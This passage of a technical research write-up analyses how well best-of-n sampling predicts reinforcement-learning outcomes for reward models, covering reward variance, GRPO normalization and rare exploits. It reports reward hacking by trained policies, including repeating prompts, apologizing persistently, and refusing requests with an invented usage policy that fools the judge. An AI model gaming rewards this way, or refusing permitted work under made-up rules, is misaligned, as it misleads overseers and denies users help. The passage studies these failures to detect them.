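| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |

The best-of-16 and PPO orders are the same except that Skywork 3B and 8B swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this well. The benchmark's correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO, so here best-of-n predicted the PPO order far better than the benchmark did.

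InternLM2 1.8B shows the difference most clearly. It was only slightly better than chance on the benchmark but came second under both best-of-n and PPO. The benchmark's pairs are of similar general quality and differ mainly in how well they suit the person. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy writes answers of much more varied quality, so a reward model that merely prefers fuller answers might do well under both methods.

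The reward models' lineage doesn't seem to have affected their ranking, perhaps because none of them shared the policy's lineage. Despite this mismatch, the policies trained with the two best reward models more than doubled their gold reward. How well best-of-n predicts PPO results may depend on whether the candidate reward models are equally far from the policy, but six reward models from two developers can't establish this.

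The agreement is also less precise than 0.94 suggests. The three Skywork reward models nearly tied under best-of-16, so the test only sorted the candidates into two good ones, three middling ones and a poor one. The rank correlation also varies by subject, from 0.94 for arts and 0.89 for society to 0.49 for lifestyle. PPO with Skywork 8B reached a gold reward of 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.022 on society questions, so its average hides large differences between subjects.

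Best-of-16 was much less useful for predicting whether PPO would help at all. Best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with all six reward models, but PPO made the policy worse with two of them, Skywork 3B and InternLM2 20B. Skywork 1B and 3B differed by less than 0.001 under best-of-16, yet PPO raised the average gold reward with the 1B model and lowered it by almost a third with the 3B model.

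## Reward models that rank alike but train differently

Skywork 1B and 3B nearly tied under best-of-n. Reward models that tie on this test can still give different results in reinforcement learning, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their sizes.

### Only the order counts under best-of-n

Applying a strictly increasing function to a reward model's scores, such as multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, for any n. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

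Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the gold reward of best-of-n as

$$G_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Here u is an answer's quantile among the base policy's scores, and Q(u) is the average gold reward of answers at that quantile. An increasing transformation changes an answer's score but not its quantile, so Q and the gold curve stay the same.

This applies only to the total score. If the total is the average of an ensemble, or a reward model's score minus a length penalty, rescaling one part can change the order of the totals and therefore which response is selected.

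A training method can also be built to ignore the sizes of the scores. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy towards the best-of-n distribution with an objective that uses only the scores' quantiles. Increasing transformations of the scores therefore don't affect it, though they can affect ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Same order, different updates

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. Reward model A scores them 1 and 0, and reward model B scores them 0.1 and 0. Best-of-2 returns the worse answer only when both draws produce it, so it picks the better one 75% of the time with either reward model. The tilted policy, which is the ideal result of KL-penalized training, gives the better answer with probability

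$$\frac{e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1+e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. At β = 0.5 that is 88% with A and 55% with B. The policy moves 0.33 nats with A but only 0.005 nats with B. Lowering β to 0.05 for B would bring it to 88% as well, so a developer who tunes the penalty for each reward model can undo a uniform rescaling.

A change in the spacing between scores is harder to undo. The next table shows three answers that two reward models rank identically, and the advantages GRPO would calculate from each model's scores.

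| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 3.67 | 4.50 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 |

No best-of-n test can distinguish these two reward models, but GRPO treats the middle answer differently under each. The middle answer has zero advantage with the first reward model, while with the second, GRPO pushes it down almost three-quarters as hard as the worst answer. If the middle answer is decent and the score of 10 is a mistake, the policy trained with the second reward model learns to avoid the decent answer too.

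In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) report a similar case from programming, with test results in place of a learned reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on contest problems. One run rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed, and the other gave a reward of 1 only for passing every test. Under best-of-n, both rewards select a fully correct program whenever the pool contains one, so best-of-n solves the same number of problems with either. But after GRPO training, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with the fractional reward and fell to 9.2% with the all-or-nothing reward.

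The all-or-nothing reward can give every answer in a group the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from that group. But a lack of signal alone should have left the model near 21%, so something else must have contributed to the fall.

### Why low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how fast a policy learns from a given reward model. Their central quantity is the reward variance, the spread of the scores over the answers that the policy gives to one prompt:

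$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. Such a reward model, which we call flat, can still rank the answers perfectly.

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the training time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

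$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The bound holds for both the gold reward and the proxy reward, with or without a KL penalty. The constant C depends on the desired gain, the penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the policy picks each token through a softmax, as language models do. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples and takes finite steps.

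The proof first shows that low variance means a small gradient. Answers that score within a distance c of the average contribute to the gradient at most in proportion to c. Answers further away are rare, because Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to the variance divided by c². Setting c to the cube root of the variance balances the two contributions, so the gradient is at most proportional to that cube root. The proof then shows that the gradient can't grow quickly. The variance increases at a rate at most proportional to its own 4/3 power, so the weights stay near their starting values for a long time.

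The bound establishes a trend but doesn't give a usable number of steps. C shrinks with the square of the answer length, so the guaranteed minimum is tiny for long answers. The bound is also loose for simple rescaling. Without a KL penalty, dividing every score by ten makes idealized training take exactly ten times as long, but the theorem guarantees only a factor of 4.6.

### A perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

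The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward and a very inaccurate one that raises it much faster. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that the policy is "tabular". In a tabular policy, every answer has its own adjustable weight, so what is learned about one answer does not carry over to similar ones.

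The accurate reward model puts all answers in the right order but gives them nearly equal scores, so training with it is slow, by the first theorem's argument. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores close to 0, in the wrong order. Policy gradient training with this model quickly raises the probability of the good answer, provided the policy already gives it reasonably often.

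For best-of-n, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for any policy and any n. Best-of-n with such a model always returns the answer with the highest gold reward in the pool, and no other reward model can improve on that.

An invented example shows how much the methods' results can differ. A policy gives 100 answers equally often, with gold rewards from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. The accurate reward model scores each answer at a hundredth of its gold reward. The inaccurate one scores the best answer 1 and every other answer at a hundredth of (1 − gold reward), so it orders only 2% of pairs correctly. The table gives the average gold reward, which is 0.505 for the base policy.

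| Reward model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 | Tilted policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Inaccurate, with one high score | 0.23 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The accurate reward model does much better than the inaccurate one under best-of-n sampling, but much worse under KL-penalized training. With the inaccurate model, best-of-n does well only when the pool is large enough to contain the best answer almost every time.

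Proposition 1 applies only to reward models with perfect accuracy. Among imperfect ones, the more accurate model can do worse under best-of-n if its mistakes are concentrated among the top scores. In simulations from *Whether or Where?*, gold reward fell as n grew under a proxy with a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

### What happened in training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO. They used ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the mathematics study, as the gold reward and trained five proxies on preference pairs it had labelled. For each proxy, a different share of the prompts had pairs drawn from the policy's own answers, and the rest had pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

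They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This leaves the order of responses within every prompt unchanged, so under best-of-n the copy would match ArmoRM at every n, which is the best possible result when ArmoRM is the gold reward.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
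|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The team standardized each reward model's scores over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so the total variance was 1. The reward variance in the table is the share of that total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, it is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which don't help a policy learn which answer to prefer.

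The flattened copy of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Even ArmoRM raised it more slowly than one of the proxies in the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The best choice of reward model therefore depends on the length of the run, but best-of-n would favour ArmoRM whatever the length.

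The flattened copy is artificial, but ArmoRM, a released reward model, also has low reward variance. However, ranking the five ordinary proxies by reward variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so a developer choosing among those five would not have had to trade one for the other.

The team repeated the experiment three times with a 1-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the correlation between reward variance and the rise in each reward after one epoch, across the five proxies and the flattened copy.

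| Experiment | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-billion-parameter policy | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1-billion-parameter policy | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| The same, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Reward variance predicted how fast the proxy reward would rise much better than it predicted how fast the answers would improve. Averaging variance with accuracy gave higher correlations with the gold gain (0.94, 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73). Each experiment had only six reward models, so all of these figures are imprecise.

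### What GRPO's division repairs

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, shrinking a reward model's scores on a prompt 1,000-fold leaves the advantages unchanged. A policy trained with the flattened copy of ArmoRM should improve about as fast as one trained with the original, unless the spread of scores becomes so small that rounding or the small constant many implementations add to the denominator matters. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with four released reward models, so they didn't test this.

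With a group of two, the division removes everything except the order, so the better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. In larger groups the spacing between scores also matters, as the example with scores of 0, 1 and 10 showed, but one answer's advantage can't exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G, or 2.65 in a group of eight. In this respect GRPO is closer to best-of-n than training with raw scores is.

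For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact effect of the division. If k of G answers are correct, the first update on a prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The bracket is the direction that makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division by σ, as in the Dr. GRPO variant, the factor is σ². Compared with an evenly split group, a group of eight with one correct answer produces an update 66% as strong with the division and 44% as strong without it.

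If all the answers are right or all are wrong, σ is zero and the group provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at Llama 3.1 8B's success rates on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, this would happen to 44% of groups of eight answers. Unlike language models that score answers out of ten, learned reward models rarely give identical scores, so they mostly avoid this problem.

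*MMR1* (2025) argues that higher reward variance still guarantees faster progress under GRPO, after "a rescaling of constants". This claim fits right-or-wrong rewards, whose variance depends on how evenly the answers split between right and wrong. It can't hold in general for learned scores, because dividing every score by ten cuts the variance by a factor of 100 but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

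The same point applies to a method that Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. It changes the scores in each group to make their variance as large as possible, while keeping their average and never reversing their order. If four equally likely answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and best-of-4 would still return the first answer. The paper reports much more efficient training than with ordinary GRPO. The larger variance can't be the direct reason, since GRPO rescales each group's scores to the same variance. But the new spacing between the scores changes the four advantages from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99, so the second answer is reinforced more and the third is discouraged more.

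### What the division leaves

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise along with signal. Suppose four answers are equally good and a reward model scores them 2.02, 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99. GRPO updates the policy as strongly as if the scores had been 8, 6, 4 and 2. *Smooth Operator* (2026), which trains vision-language models on spatial tasks, describes this problem for groups in which every answer earns a very low reward. To correct it, the paper shrinks the advantages when the rewards are small.

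If the small differences are systematic, the policy can learn to exploit them. A reward model might add 0.01 points for a bulleted list on prompts where it otherwise barely separates the answers. Training on raw scores would hardly change the policy, but GRPO would push it towards lists as strongly as if the bonus were large. Best-of-n would also favour lists, so it could reveal the problem with GRPO, though it would overstate the problem for training on raw scores.

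The division also can't rebalance a reward with several parts. *MO-GRPO* (2025) tested GRPO on a toy problem with three rewards whose variances were 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO both learned the two lower-variance rewards slowly or not at all. If the three rewards were independent, the one with the lowest variance would contribute less than 1% of the total variance. A flat reward model added to a correctness reward could have almost no influence on training for the same reason.

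Estimating the average from the group itself adds another error. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the division rescales this bias but doesn't remove it. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer's true advantage before division is 0.95. In a group of eight, the estimate averages 0.83 because the correct answer itself raises the group's average.

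### How PPO implementations normalize

PPO implementations vary, but they commonly shift and scale the reward model's scores using a single mean and standard deviation, either fixed before training or updated during it. They also commonly standardize the advantages over the whole batch. Neither step gives each prompt its own scale, whereas GRPO does.

Suppose a batch has two prompts with two answers each. The reward model scores the first pair 1 and 0, and the second pair 0.001 and 0. If the value function predicts each prompt's average correctly, the advantages are:

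| Normalization | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±0.5 | ±0.0005 |
| One standard deviation for the batch | ±1.41 | ±0.0014 |
| One standard deviation per prompt (GRPO) | ±1 | ±1 |

Batch normalization corrects the overall scale but leaves the second prompt with a thousandth of the first prompt's influence. This is why the flattened copy of ArmoRM stayed slow in the RLOO experiment, where Razin and colleagues normalized each reward model's rewards with one mean and one standard deviation. They also tried dividing by the square root of the average reward variance. This is still a single number for each reward model, and the link between variance and proxy gain remained.

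Multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments either. They point out that this also enlarges the noise in the gradient estimates. Another likely reason is that they used the Adam optimizer, which adapts its step size to the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of a uniform rescaling.

In PPO, normalizing advantages across a batch does not fully correct for differences in the scale of reward models' scores, because the KL penalty is usually part of the reward and is scaled along with the scores. If one reward model's scores are ten times closer together than another's, its penalty is still, in effect, ten times as strong. GRPO implementations that keep the penalty as a separate term in the loss avoid this because they standardize the scores before adding the penalty.

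### A flat reward model can look safe

A reward model whose scores vary little may show no overoptimization because training barely optimized the policy against it. Suppose two reward models rank all answers alike and have normally distributed scores, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy for the first gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward and moves 2 nats from the initial policy. The tilted policy for the second gains 0.2 standard deviations and moves 0.02 nats. If gold reward peaks at a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, it will fall only in the first run, although both reward models have the same faults.

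Best-of-16 raises both proxies by 1.77 standard deviations, so it would reveal the fall in both cases. The second training run applied less pressure than best-of-2, which raises a proxy by 0.56 standard deviations, so it couldn't have confirmed or refuted the best-of-16 warning. Someone who compared the two might conclude, without enough evidence, that best-of-n had given a false alarm.

A fair comparison of exploitability therefore holds the amount of optimization constant instead of the number of training steps. One way is to measure the proxy gain in standard deviations of the base policy's scores within a prompt. Another is to compare policies trained with the same method at equal KL divergence. Razin and colleagues found that a policy trained on the perfectly accurate but flattened reward model improved slowly, but needed much less divergence to reach a given gold reward than policies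 trained on the inaccurate proxies.

High reward variance brings the opposite risk. The next table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy that was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback and then trained using GRPO with four released reward models. The team standardized scores separately for each reward model and for the gold model.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
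|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 71.6% | 0.51 | 0.290 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 73.7% | 0.52 | 0.281 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 73.7% | 0.80 | 0.274 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 67.6% | 1.03 | 0.279 |

The proxy gain doubled from the first row to the last, but the gold gain hardly changed. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy, and most of its extra proxy reward brought no improvement in the answers. The wider spread of its scores explains only a small part of the doubling. An equally large shift towards high-scoring answers adds more points when the scores are further apart, but the standard deviation within prompts was only 13% higher in the last row than in the first.

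### Adding reward variance to the test

A best-of-n test already stores everything needed to measure reward variance. For each reward model, the developer calculates the variance of its scores on each prompt, averages over the prompts and divides by the variance of all the scores together:

$$\text{within-prompt share} = \frac{\text{average over prompts of } \mathrm{Var}_y[r(x,y)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x,y}[r(x,y)]}$$

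This calculation needs no gold labels or new answers. Dividing by the total variance makes the result independent of the reward model's units. Razin and colleagues used 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, fewer than most best-of-n tests generate.

A reward model's average variance can be high even if its rewards barely vary on half of the prompts, so the variance for each prompt is worth plotting too. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of prompts with variance above zero. This suits right-or-wrong rewards and judges that often give tied scores, but for a learned reward model the share would nearly always be close to 100%.

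The interpretation depends on the training method. With PPO or RLOO, a low share means that training may be slow and that a run that looks safe may have applied little pressure. With GRPO, the size of the spread matters less than whether the small differences reflect quality, which the gold scores in the pool can help show. No study has established a threshold below which a reward model is too flat.

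A reward model's variance depends on the policy whose answers it scores. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can train one starting policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly. In their experiments, the four released reward models had variances of 0.50 to 0.64 on the fine-tuned Llama policy's answers, but only 0.26 to 0.34 on those of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. A similar difference might have contributed to the reversals among the seventeen reward models from RewardBench 2, which would be easy to check by measuring reward variance on the stored answers.

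A developer who has gold labels can also use the same pool to separate harmful ranking mistakes from harmless ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores all the worse answers below the policy's average. Policy gradient training tends to make such answers less likely, so confusing them with better ones is unlikely to make the policy produce them more often. Like reward variance, this measure changes with the policy, so a developer who moves to a new base policy has to recalculate both.

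## Exploits too rare for sampling to find

Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to give answers that the base policy almost never gave. Best-of-n can pick an answer only if it is among the n samples drawn from the base policy. Suppose a reward model overrates a bad answer that the base policy writes once in a million tries. A best-of-n test would almost certainly miss this exploit, but after a long training run the policy could end up giving that answer every time.

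### One answer in a million

If the base policy gives an exploit with probability q, a pool of n answers contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q of one in a million, that is 0.1% at n = 1,024, and an even chance takes about 690,000 answers. Always giving the exploit costs a policy log(1/q), or only 13.8 nats of KL divergence, and giving it occasionally costs much less. If a policy gives the exploit in a share α of its answers and otherwise writes as before, the divergence is

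$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

| Share of answers that use the exploit | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 nats |
| 10% | 1.06 nats |
| 48% | 5.9 nats |
| 100% | 13.8 nats |

Best-of-1,024 sampling also moves the policy 5.9 nats, but it produces the exploit only 0.1% of the time, compared with 48% under reinforcement learning, because best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times more likely.

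A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the exploit. If the starting policy gives the exploit with probability q and all other answers score the same, the ideal penalized policy gives it about half the time when it outscores them by β log(1/q), where β is the penalty coefficient. Kim and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 for one of their policies. With that coefficient, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would need a lead of 0.69 points.

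Published runs often diverge by more than 13.8 nats. Some of the PPO and RLOO runs described earlier ended 14 to 261 nats from their starting points. Totals for GRPO are harder to find. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) plots the divergence of its RLOO runs as an average per token. At its limit of 512 tokens per answer, an average of just 0.027 nats per token adds up to 13.8 nats. Much of the divergence in a long run may be harmless drift, though, so these totals show only that such a run could have learned the exploit.

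### How training can reach a rare answer

Reinforcement learning also has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. A run with a million episodes would draw the exploit about once, and one reward is unlikely to establish it. In the GRPO experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the first exploit to take hold in each main run had already been rewarded between 234 and 804 times when it took hold.

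Training can lead a policy to a rare exploit through partial versions of it. Suppose the exploit combines six habits, such as praising the question or announcing that the answer is correct. The base policy shows each habit independently in a tenth of its answers, so all six occur together once in a million answers. If each habit adds a point to the proxy reward, training can reinforce them separately. Any given habit appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight answers. Making one habit universal increases the KL divergence from the base policy by log 10, or 2.3 nats, and making all six universal increases it by 13.8 nats.

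Best-of-1,024 would return an answer with three habits on 27% of prompts, four on 67% and five on 5%. If every habit makes the answer a little worse, the gold reward falls as n grows, and the test gives a fair warning without finding the full exploit. If the damage starts only with the sixth habit, the gold curve shows no problem, but training goes on to add the remaining habits. If partial versions of the exploit get no extra reward, neither best-of-n sampling nor reinforcement learning is likely to find it.

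In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language-model judge so that it gave a bonus for certain words, formats, blessings or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one bias at a time. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. They suspect that in the other two, the policy showed the rewarded behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it.

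On both datasets, exploitation in the six successful cases began sooner when the habit was more strongly associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. On the medical dataset, it began at step 68 for the habit with the strongest association and at step 460 for the one with the weakest. Six runs are few, but the pattern fits the idea that ordinary improvement can make a rare habit common enough to exploit.

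### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can gain enormous proxy reward while staying very close to the base policy. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

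If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. If F̄(t) is the base policy's probability of exceeding t, the cost is roughly

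$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises. For example, let F̄(t) be t⁻³ and c be 10:

| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 nats | About 15 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats | About 15 |
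| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | About 15 |

In the last row, the policy's outputs are almost the same as before, so if V is light-tailed, their average true value can barely rise.

Best-of-1,000 on the same scores gains about 12 points at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. It could not imitate the policy in the last row, because it would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ samples to have a 50% chance of drawing even one of that policy's answers. Best-of-n is therefore a poor test of the tail beyond roughly the top 1/n.

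Instead of best-of-n, Kwa and colleagues analyse the similar method of keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base level as the threshold rises. A best-of-n gold curve should likewise rise at first and then fall back, but the fall might begin only at values of n far too large to use in practice.

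The proxy curve is a partial check. With the tail in the example, the winner's average proxy reward doubles whenever n grows eightfold. With normally distributed scores, an eightfold increase from n = 125 to n = 1,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. A proxy curve that keeps accelerating against log n is therefore a warning, but one that flattens gives no information about rarer answers.

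### How heavy the tails are

The team looked for heavy tails in two released reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat looked approximately normal, with a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, while OpenAssistant's looked light-tailed. The scores Aouad and colleagues plotted for another reward model were skewed but also showed no sign of a heavy upper tail.

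A sample of 16,000 answers is too small to reveal what happens at one in a million, so the team also used gradients to search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that gave this string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average proxy reward would rise by only about 0.026 points, far less than from selecting ordinary answers at the same divergence. An exploit made of fluent text is a much more realistic danger than a string of near-random tokens.

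Kwa and colleagues themselves raise most of the following objections to applying the theorem to language models. A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards are bounded and can only approximate a heavy tail. The theorem proves that a bad policy with low divergence exists, but not that training finds it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. GRPO adds some protection, because dividing by each group's standard deviation caps the advantage of any single answer, however extreme its score.

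Light-tailed errors don't make a reward model safe either. If the error were light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value had no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty would let the ideal policy's true value grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw it fall in practice, so the error probably depends on the true value. A footnote in the paper gives an example where the true value V is standard normal and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. Nearly all the highest proxy rewards then come from mediocre answers with large errors. The footnote gives the limit of the average true value as 0. It should be 1, because among those answers the ones with V near 1 need the least error to reach a high proxy reward, but the average true value still doesn't grow without limit.

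### Bad answers that trained policies have found

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained attacker policies to find exploits. An attacker's reward was the target model's score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score, provided the target scored the answer above the base policy's average. The attacker learned to write answers on which the two models disagreed. The team trained it with RLOO, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the attacker's answer higher than an ordinary one and human judges preferred the ordinary one.

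| Reward model | What it overrated | Success of the attacker | Success of prolonged ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The last column shows results for an ordinary policy that the team trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a separate test with a gold reward model, this overtraining succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 99% for the attacker. The overtrained policies mostly wrote good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. These reward models therefore had serious faults that training could find, but ordinary training mostly didn't find them in runs of this length. The attacker had an advantage because the second reward model guided it towards the target's mistakes.

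Bukharin and colleagues report no best-of-n test on the base policy. Such a test would probably have revealed some of the faults but not others. A chatbot might occasionally repeat a prompt, but it would almost never write a long answer without any punctuation. If an answer has 30 natural places for punctuation and the policy independently skips each one 5% of the time, it skips all 30 once in about 10³⁹ answers.

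The apology exploit in the R2M paper looks much easier to find. Huang and colleagues give a brief illustration in which a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy then apologized persistently until training collapsed. They give no best-of-n result for this example. If the base policy apologized in 1% of its answers, 15% of pools of 16 answers and practically all pools of 1,024 would contain an apology, so a test of ordinary size should have revealed the preference.

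In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate exploit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO, without a KL penalty, against a small judge that reasons before it scores. The trained model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its own refusal appropriate. The gold judge, the much larger gpt-oss-120b, also gave these responses high scores. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the trained model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

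It is unclear how often the base policy wrote such refusals before training. Even if they were common, a best-of-n test with gpt-oss-120b as the gold measure would have missed the fault, because that judge also rated them highly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem. Judges who used a medical rubric preferred the trained policy to the base policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base policy on 78.4%. If the gold measure uses the same incomplete rubric as the proxy, sampling more responses can't reveal flaws that the rubric omits.

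### Frequency before training

Lyu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether rarity protects a reward model. They studied judges that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one and sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They sorted these exploits into 14 families and, before training, measured how often the policy wrote each one and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers sampled per training step gives the exploit's exposure, the expected number of times per step that the judge would reward it.

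The base policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, wrote answers from any of these families only 19 times in 174,760. GRPO run directly on this policy never led to exploitation in 300 steps. The team therefore added the exploits to a short round of fine-tuning to make them more common. Of the 33 main runs that followed, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure appeared first. Ranking the exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone picked out the first one in only 6 of those runs.

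Every exploit that took hold in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92, which means that at least 0.75% of all sampled answers were accepted exploits. A pool of 1,024 answers would almost always contain an exploit that common. So in these experiments, GRPO used only exploits that a best-of-n pool could already have contained. That is reassuring for short runs, but the study covers only one small policy, 300 steps and known exploits.

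An exploit can also be in the pool without showing in the gold curve. The vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of all answers to hard problems, and most of those answers were correct. Best-of-n would have to choose at random among the accepted answers, and an exploit at the threshold would make up about 4% of them. A developer would learn more by counting the bad answers that the judge accepts.

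A policy can still learn a rarer exploit if the run is longer or the policy is a different one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge learned to give generic answers with no content. That run used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, and started from a pretrained model without instruction tuning, which may write such answers more often than an instruction-tuned model.

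### Looking further than one pool

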